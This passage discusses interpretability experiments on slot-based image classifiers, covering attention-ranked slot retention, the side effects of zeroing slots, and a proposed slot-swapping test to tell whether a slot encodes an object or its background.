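Behrad and colleagues also kept only three slots at a time. The three with the highest attention gave an F1 of 73.8 percent, close to the full model's 80.4. The three with the lowest attention still gave 36.9 percent, far above chance for 24 types of composition. Either the low-attention regions help identify the composition, or their slots contain information about the rest of the picture.

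Zeroed slots are unnatural inputs, like grey patches in an image. When all seven were set to zero, the probability fell by only about 0.40, because the network's learned constants still produce an output. Removing a slot instead of zeroing it would avoid this problem in networks that accept any number of slots.

If a classifier labels a gull in a forest "landbird", and deleting the gull's slot changes the answer to "waterbird", the slot mattered, but the reason could be the gull or the forest that leaked into its slot. Swapping slots would help tell these two explanations apart. Someone could paste the same gull onto a lake, encode that picture, and replace the original gull slot with the new one, leaving the forest's slots untouched. If the answer changes even though the bird is the same, the slot also contained information about the bird's surroundings.
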